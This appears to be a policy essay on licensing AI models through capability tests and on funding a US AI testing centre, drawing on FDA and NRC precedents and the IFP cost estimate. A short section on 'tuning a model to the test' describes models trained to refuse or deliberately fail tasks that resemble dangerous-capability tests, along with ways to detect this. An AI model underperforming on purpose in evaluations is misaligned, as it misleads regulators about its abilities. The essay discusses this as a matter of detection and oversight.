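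A developer that sets its own threshold can also change it. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The company says its models may give attackers significant help but don't meet the new definition. The new wording may be clearer, but a company shouldn't be able to redefine a legal threshold in this way when its own models are approaching it.

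### When to test again

A pass applies only to the system the laboratory tested. Further training, new tools, different agent software or a larger token budget could raise the score, so a licensing rule should require a new test after any substantial change of this kind. A pass should also expire after a fixed period even if the developer changes nothing, because users may find better ways to draw out the model's abilities. Anthropic plans to publish a general risk report every three to six months, and that interval might be a reasonable starting point for the expiry period.

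A full test after every minor update would be impractical. A developer can instead check whether a new model goes beyond one it has already assessed, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 does. This saves work, but any mistake in the older assessment carries over to the new model.

For small updates, a laboratory could run the old and new versions on the same tasks and compare the scores. The old version should be the last one that was fully tested, not the previous update. Otherwise ten updates could each add one point, and no single comparison would show the ten-point rise.

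The rule also has to restrict retakes. A model exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each time. If the developer can test it five times, each with a new set of tasks, the chance that the model passes at least once is about 23%. The regulator could prevent this by combining the results of all the attempts.

### Tuning a model to the test

A developer that wants a low score could train its model to refuse or fail tasks that resemble the test. OpenAI has a good defence against refusals, which is to count them as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. This can overestimate a model's ability, but that is safer here than underestimating it. However, it wouldn't catch a model that deliberately gave wrong answers.

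To check whether a developer had tuned a model to score low, testers could add equally difficult tasks in an unfamiliar format. If the model did much worse on the familiar tasks than on the new ones, they would have reason to suspect tuning. A regulator could also compare results across the industry. If many models scored just below 55.8% and almost none just above it, some developers had probably aimed to score just low enough to pass.

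### The comparison with drug approval

American drug regulators have used a rule much like the one in the worked example. In 2007, researchers linked the diabetes drug rosiglitazone to heart attacks. The following year, the FDA told makers of new drugs for type 2 diabetes to show that their products did not raise cardiovascular risk too much. It measured this risk with a risk ratio, the rate of events such as heart attacks and strokes among patients on the drug divided by the rate in a comparison group.

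Before approval, the upper end of the ratio's 95% interval had to be below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, approval was in effect conditional, because the company generally had to run another trial afterward to show that it was below 1.3. A drug with an estimated ratio of 1.0, meaning no added risk, would still fail if the trial was so small that the interval reached 2.0. The company had the burden of proof and paid for the extra patients needed to meet it.

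The rule was expensive, since the trials often involved thousands of patients over several years. Most found no unacceptable increase in risk, and the FDA moved away from the requirement in 2020. But in 2015, one trial unexpectedly found that empagliflozin reduced cardiovascular deaths by 38%. Doctors might not have learned this for years if the FDA had asked only for evidence that the drug lowered blood sugar.

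An AI regulator could copy the FDA's use of the upper end of the confidence interval, but its evidence would be weaker. The diabetes trials counted heart attacks, which were the harm the FDA was worried about and are common enough to count in a few thousand patients. A hacking test only counts successes at practice tasks. Its results also depend on how skilfully the testers prompt the model, and the model can be given new tools after approval.

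## What the infrastructure costs and who should pay

Congress gave the American testing centre up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, and proposals for its annual budget range from $20 million to about $100 million. Even the highest figure is a tiny share of the federal budget of about $7 trillion. Deciding where the money should come from is harder, because whoever pays for a test may gain some influence over the result.

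### What Congress has provided

NIST's AI work was short of money before the testing centre existed. In 2023, Anthropic asked Congress to increase funding for that work by $15 million and add 22 posts. The administration's request for NIST already included about 11 of those posts and $5 million of the increase. By Anthropic's count, fiscal 2020 was the last year for which Congress had fully met NIST's AI funding request.

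For fiscal 2026, which began on 1 October 2025, Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI, including $10 million for the centre, according to a letter asking for more funding from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organisations (ARI, 2026). The centre had received the same amount in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, brought its budget to about $15 million a year.

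For fiscal 2027, the administration asked Congress to raise the centre's budget to $27 million and pay for 34 new AI posts, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). (NIST's own slides give $28 million.) But it also wanted to cut NIST as a whole, as did the House of Representatives. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, give these figures:

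| | Fiscal 2026, enacted | Fiscal 2027, request | Fiscal 2027, House bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST total | $1,847 million | $854 million | $1,300 million |
| Total without earmarks | $1,184 million | $854 million | $1,025 million |
| Laboratory programmes | $844 million | $729 million | $725 million |

Excluding earmarks, which are sums that members of Congress reserve for particular projects, the president's request would cut NIST's budget by 28% and the House bill would cut it by 13%. The House would give the laboratories slightly less than the president requested. The testing centre could therefore grow while the rest of NIST, including the metrologists the centre needs, shrinks.

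In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed $1.1 billion for NIST, according to its summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, which gives no figure for the centre. By early December, the two chambers had not agreed on a final bill, and the government was running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Stopgap laws usually let agencies continue existing work at the previous year's rate, as Congress' *Public Law 119-37* (2025) did. At that rate, CAISSI has about $10 million a year. It may have less to spend than in the summer, because the loan covered only the two previous fiscal years.

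A separate draft bill, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would authorise more, at $20 million a year for the centre from fiscal 2027 to 2032. An authorisation sets out what an agency may do and how much Congress may give it, but Congress must still appropriate the money. The sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the amount insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but then withdrew the amendment. "It is not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required," he said, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

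### The Institute for Progress estimate

The most detailed public estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that also signed the letter asking for more money. In 2026 it listed the jobs the administration had given CAISI and estimated how many people each would need. A "limited" centre would cost $26 million a year, close to the administration's request. It could run basic tests for weapons and hacking abilities, but would have little capacity to work with industry or other countries. An "equipped" centre, able to do everything on the list, would cost $84 million.

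Most of the money would pay for specialists. IFP started with a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025, and multiplied it by 1.8 to cover benefits, buildings and other running costs. This gives about $351,000 a person. Dividing the cost of each workstream by that figure gives almost exact whole numbers of people:

| Workstream | Annual cost | Specialists |
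|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Total | $52.0 million | 148 |

IFP then added other costs. These are roughly what its percentages produce:

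1. One support worker for every six specialists adds about $8.7 million. (IFP gives a range of one for every six to one for every ten.)
2. A further 10% for overhead adds $6.1 million, for a subtotal of about $66.7 million.
3. Contracts and grants, at 10% of that subtotal, add $6.7 million.
4. Computing, at 8% of it, adds $5.3 million.

The published percentages give a total of about $79 million, or $74 million with fewer support staff, which is short of $84 million. Extra leadership or briefing staff might explain the difference. The model may also include some overhead twice, since the multiplier of 1.8 already covers running costs.

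Two outside comparisons suggest that the total is about right. The administration's request is about $470,000 for each of its 34 new posts, if all the posts are for the centre, and IFP's equipped centre would cost about $490,000 per staff member. Britain's AI Security Institute reported funding of £66 million a year in 2025 (roughly $85–90 million).

IFP also claims that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's institute as a share of the government's budget. This seems too high. Britain's total public spending is about £1.3 trillion a year, and the institute's share of that, applied to the $7 trillion US federal budget, would be about $360 million. IFP probably used a narrower definition of the British budget. Budget share is a poor guide to how much to spend anyway, because testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one.

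Higher salaries could raise the estimate. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that the experts the centre needs could easily earn more in the private sector. An extra $100,000 for each of the 148 specialists would add about $15 million a year before benefits. Obernolte's bill would allow higher pay for no more than 15 people, capped at the vice president's official salary of just under $300,000. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research centre that could compete with industry for staff, which would make hiring easier but raise the cost of each employee.

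### Tests that wear out

IFP assumes that a test "can run for many years before needing major updates". If so, the centre could hire many engineers at the start and later move them to other work, such as running the tests. But AI models may saturate a difficult general benchmark in about two years.

The 70 specialists who develop tests and standards might need two years to build a full set, at a staff cost of about $49 million. Replacing the set would cost an average of about $6 million a year if it lasted eight years, and about $25 million a year if it lasted two. In the two-year case, the whole team would have to start again as soon as it finished, leaving none of those specialists free to run the tests. If the centre had to hire another 35 specialists to run them, that would add about $20 million a year at IFP's rates, bringing the total to about $104 million, which is close to Obernolte's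 figure.

This calculation is too pessimistic because it treats everything as wearing out at once. A simulated office or a program for running agents can outlast the tasks inside it, and reporting standards should last even longer. Language models can also do some of the building, as when CAISI used them to fill its replica of Google's office software with files. But specialists will still need to design and check new attacks and harder tasks.

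The computing budget looks more doubtful. At the prices DeepSeek charged for V4 Pro, a budget of a million weighted tokens cost at most about $7 per attempt, so a budget of 100 million would cost up to $700. Running 285 hacking tasks five times each would then cost about $1 million, and $5.3 million would pay for about five such tests a year. Most tasks don't need so many tokens, and developers may let the centre use their models for free. But the tests that matter most for licensing are the ones in which extra tokens might reveal a dangerous ability.

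IFP doesn't give separate costs for uplift studies either. A study large enough to detect a doubling from 5% to 10% needs about 870 people. Paying them $50 an hour for 13 hours each would cost about $570,000, not including recruitment, task design and marking. A study in a physical laboratory would cost much more.

The estimate is also for a centre that advises the government, not one whose results decide whether a company gets a licence. Licensing would require repeat tests, fuller records and staff to defend the results on appeal. Other parts of NIST would also need money for reference models, comparisons between laboratories and accreditation, so $84 million is probably nearer the minimum than the maximum for the whole infrastructure.

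### Ways to pay

| Source of money | Stability | Could it provide $84 million a year? | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriations | Low | Yes, if Congress agrees | Good from developers, weaker from politicians |
| Money moved within NIST or Commerce | Low | Perhaps, at the expense of other work | The same, with more power for department officials |
| Paid work for other agencies | Low | No | Good from developers, but the customers choose the questions |
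| Gifts through a NIST foundation | Depends on donors | Unlikely | Poor if developers are the donors |
| Opt-in fees from developers | Low, because they can leave | Unlikely | Depends on who controls the money |
| Compulsory levy or licence fees | High once in law | Yes | Good if companies can't bargain over the amount |

Congress can easily afford the centre, but it rarely pays on time. President Trump signed the law funding NIST for fiscal 2026 on 23 January, almost four months into the fiscal year (House Appropriations Committee, *Advancing American Strength*, 2026). Before that, the government had shut down for 43 days. Unrelated disputes can also delay funding. In June 2026, senators postponed work on the bill that funds NIST, probably in part because of a dispute over a Justice Department fund (Kuo, *Senate Appropriators Postpone Their Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Spending Bills*, 2026).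 A testing centre will struggle to offer good engineers three-year jobs if it can't count on next year's budget.

The appropriations process gives some protection against a hostile administration. For fiscal 2026, Congress rejected a proposal to cut NIST's research and standards work by $150 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. But congressional funding doesn't protect the centre's findings. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Multi-year appropriations would make the budget more stable but wouldn't stop officials from dismissing a director.

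IFP suggests that NIST could move money to the centre from its main research account, about 70% of which IFP says is flexible. Raising the centre's funding from $27 million to $84 million would take $57 million, or about 8% of the $729 million that the administration requested for the laboratories. That request would already cut quantum research by $28 million and biotechnology by $19 million. A further transfer might damage the measurement research that is the best reason for keeping the centre at NIST. The Commerce Department also has a fund, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year, for one-off expenses. It could pay for secure computers but is a bad way to pay salaries.

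Other agencies could pay the centre for work or lend it staff. The Department of Energy, for instance, could pay the centre to test a model before the department uses it in a laboratory. IFP considers these arrangements too small to support even a limited centre. If they became the main source of money, the centre would test whatever its customers needed that year, and nobody would pay for research on elicitation or error estimates.

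The EPIC Act, a bill that Congress hasn't passed, would create a non-profit foundation to accept money from companies and philanthropies for NIST's work. That money could suit fellowships or training, but using it for tests would be risky, as the National Institutes of Health (NIH) found with a $100 million trial of moderate drinking. Alcohol companies had promised most of the trial's funding through NIH's foundation. NIH stopped the trial in 2018 after learning that its own staff had courted the companies, and reviewers doubted that the design was impartial.

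A pooled fund can partly separate testers from their donors. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes one for independent assessors, modelled partly on the AI Safety Fund, which the Meridian Institute ran independently at first. The fund would need rules on who qualifies as an assessor and which methods assessors may use, but even good rules would not prevent donors from ending their contributions.

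Companies can also contribute work instead of money, as Scale AI did with the DualChem benchmark that FedScoop described. This is cheap for the government. But Meta, which develops AI models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025, so a regulator would want someone with no ties to Meta to check the benchmark's questions before they counted towards a licence.

The Federation of American Scientists would finance its clearinghouse through opt-in fees, which a developer could stop paying. If the five companies with testing agreements split a budget of $84 million equally, each would pay about $17 million, and losing one would cut the clearinghouse's income by a fifth. Its managers might therefore worry about losing fees when an auditor was about to publish a bad result.

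A compulsory fee removes that threat, but it requires a law. The law must also let the centre keep the money, because federal agencies normally have to hand their receipts to the Treasury. Congress often makes exceptions. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft spending bill (2026) would let the International Trade Administration, another part of the Commerce Department, keep $12 million in fees. Obernolte's draft bill has no such clause for the testing centre. It would also forbid any government to regulate developers using information they share with the centre, so the centre it funds could not easily support a licensing scheme.

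### Regulators that live on fees

Drug companies have helped pay for the FDA's reviews since 1992. In fiscal 2026, a company paid about $4.7 million to submit a new drug application with clinical data, and companies also pay annual fees. Industry money covers roughly two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs.

The fees sped up approvals, as the companies wanted. The FDA hired many more reviewers, and congressional auditors found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. They also found that the share of new drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons rose slightly, from about 3.1% in the eight years before the fees to 3.5% in the eight years after. With so few withdrawals, that difference could easily be due to chance.

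The evidence of a problem is better for the deadlines that came with the money. In exchange for the fees, the FDA promised to finish most reviews within a set time. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data, and the researchers made corrections but stood by their main finding. If they are right, officials under time pressure approved some drugs they would otherwise have examined longer.

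Companies also have influence over the FDA when the fees come up for renewal. The law authorizing the fees expires every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its goals with the industry. When Congress was slow to renew the fees in 2022, the FDA's head warned staff of possible layoffs. The agency therefore has a reason to keep the companies satisfied, even though no individual fee depends on approval.

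By law, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, apart from some excluded costs. It charges annual fees and bills for reviews at a standard rate of about $320 an hour. In 2018 Congress excluded the cost of developing rules for advanced reactors from this requirement, so taxpayers pay for work that could benefit every future applicant. Hourly billing gives companies a financial reason to object whenever reviewers ask another question.

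These precedents support compulsory fees for AI tests, with some changes. The fee should be the same whether the model passes or fails, and the developer should pay it before testing begins. The law could set a short deadline for starting a test but let the laboratory extend the test if it gives written reasons. The amount should be set by a formula in the law instead of negotiations every five years.

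AI developers could afford to fund testing through fees like those the FDA charges drug companies. At the FDA's price, 18 applications a year would bring in about $84 million. Each fee would be about 3% of the roughly $160 million it costs to rent the computing for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. But hundreds of drug companies pay the FDA, while only a handful of developers make the most capable AI models, so each developer would provide a much larger share of the testers' income. The testers would therefore need stronger protection from the developers' influence.

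### Which costs developers could carry

A fee for a service works well when one company gets the benefit. But many parts of a measurement infrastructure are public goods, which help everyone whether or not they paid. If NIST found a better way to estimate the error in a hacking test, every laboratory could use it.

| Work | Who benefits | Suitable source of money |
|---|---|---|
| Research on validity, elicitation and error | Everyone who runs or uses tests | Taxpayers |
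| New test sets, reference models and comparisons between laboratories | All laboratories, developers and regulators | Taxpayers or an industry levy |
| Independent experts on standards committees | Buyers, users and small companies | Taxpayers |
| Tests of foreign models with public weights | The government and the public | Taxpayers |
| Tests that a developer needs for a licence | That developer, and the public | Fees from the developer |
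| Retests after an update | That developer, and the public | Fees from the developer |
| Accreditation of a laboratory | That laboratory | Fees from the laboratory |

NIST already splits its costs between its customers and Congress. It charges more than $1,000 for three jars of its reference peanut butter and bills laboratories for accreditation, but Congress funds most of the research behind both.

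Companies could buy little of the centre's work as a service. In the cost model, only the monitoring and testing workstream, at $13.7 million, consists largely of running tests. With its share of support staff, overhead, contracts and computing, it would cost about $22 million of the centre's $84 million budget. Some of that pays for tracking foreign AI and testing Chinese models, whose developers have no reason to pay an American agency. Service fees would therefore cover at most about a quarter of the budget. A regulator could charge more than each test costs and spend the surplus on research, but research funding would then fall in any year when companies released fewer models.

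An industry-wide levy could pay for some of the rest. Public companies fund the audit regulator PCAOB this way, through charges based on their market value, and its budget was nearly $400 million in 2025. An AI levy could be based on each company's spending on computing. The amount owed would then not depend on the company's test results, and a company could not avoid paying by keeping its best model for internal use.

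The best arrangement is probably a mixture of funding sources. Congress would pay for methods research, tests of foreign models and a core staff, preferably for several years at a time. Developers would pay compulsory fees for legally required tests, and a separate office would collect the fees so that testers never had to negotiate with the companies. A foundation could still pay for fellowships, as long as it refused gifts for tests of a donor's own products.

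### The case against more public money

The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* would cut total funding for the departments and agencies it covers by $670 million. The committee says the bill "right-sizes federal agencies". Any request for more AI testing money would compete with police, weather forecasting and the rest of NIST for that smaller total.

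One objection to this particular spending is that AI developers are rich and create the risks, so they should pay to measure them. They already do a lot of testing, and even IFP says that industry "excels at general capability evaluations". Another is that the centre may not be able to use the money well while it has no permanent director. Collin Burns, whom the White House pushed out in April after four days, had left Anthropic, given up valuable stock and moved across the country to take the job, according to The Next Web. Other specialists will have noticed this, and higher salaries may not reassure them.

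Some of the new money would also pay for things other than measuring danger. Of the $16 million increase requested, $5 million is for publishing evaluations and "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". The administration's stated aims for the whole increase include American dominance of the AI market. Taxpayers who want neutral tests might reasonably object to funding these goals.

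A good argument for public funding is that developers can pay for tests of their own models but have little reason to pay for methods that would help a competitor or make their own models look more dangerous. Jake Taylor, who established CAISI at NIST and now runs an AI company, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that AI abilities are growing much faster than anyone's capacity to check them, and that closing the gap requires public, standardised testing tools. NTIA has also recommended federal support for the technical infrastructure that independent evaluators need.

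The government needs its own expertise even if industry pays for the infrastructure. Officials who can't run a test will have trouble judging a private auditor's report. The Federal News Network commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) calls for the government to start rebuilding its expertise now.

The sums are small compared with the possible damage. Raising the centre's budget from $10 million to $84 million a year would pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by about 0.07 percentage points, or one in 1,350. A disaster of that size is plausible, since the covid pandemic cost the United States trillions of dollars. But nobody can show that better tests would reduce the risk by that much, and they would reduce it only if somebody acted on the results.

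The objections about management are stronger, but they are reasons to attach conditions to the money. Congress could raise the budget in steps, starting with the $27 million the administration has already requested, and release more as the centre fills its posts and publishes its methods. It could also require the centre to report what each test cost to build and how long it remained useful. After two or three years, Congress would have figures to replace IFP's assumption that tests last many years.
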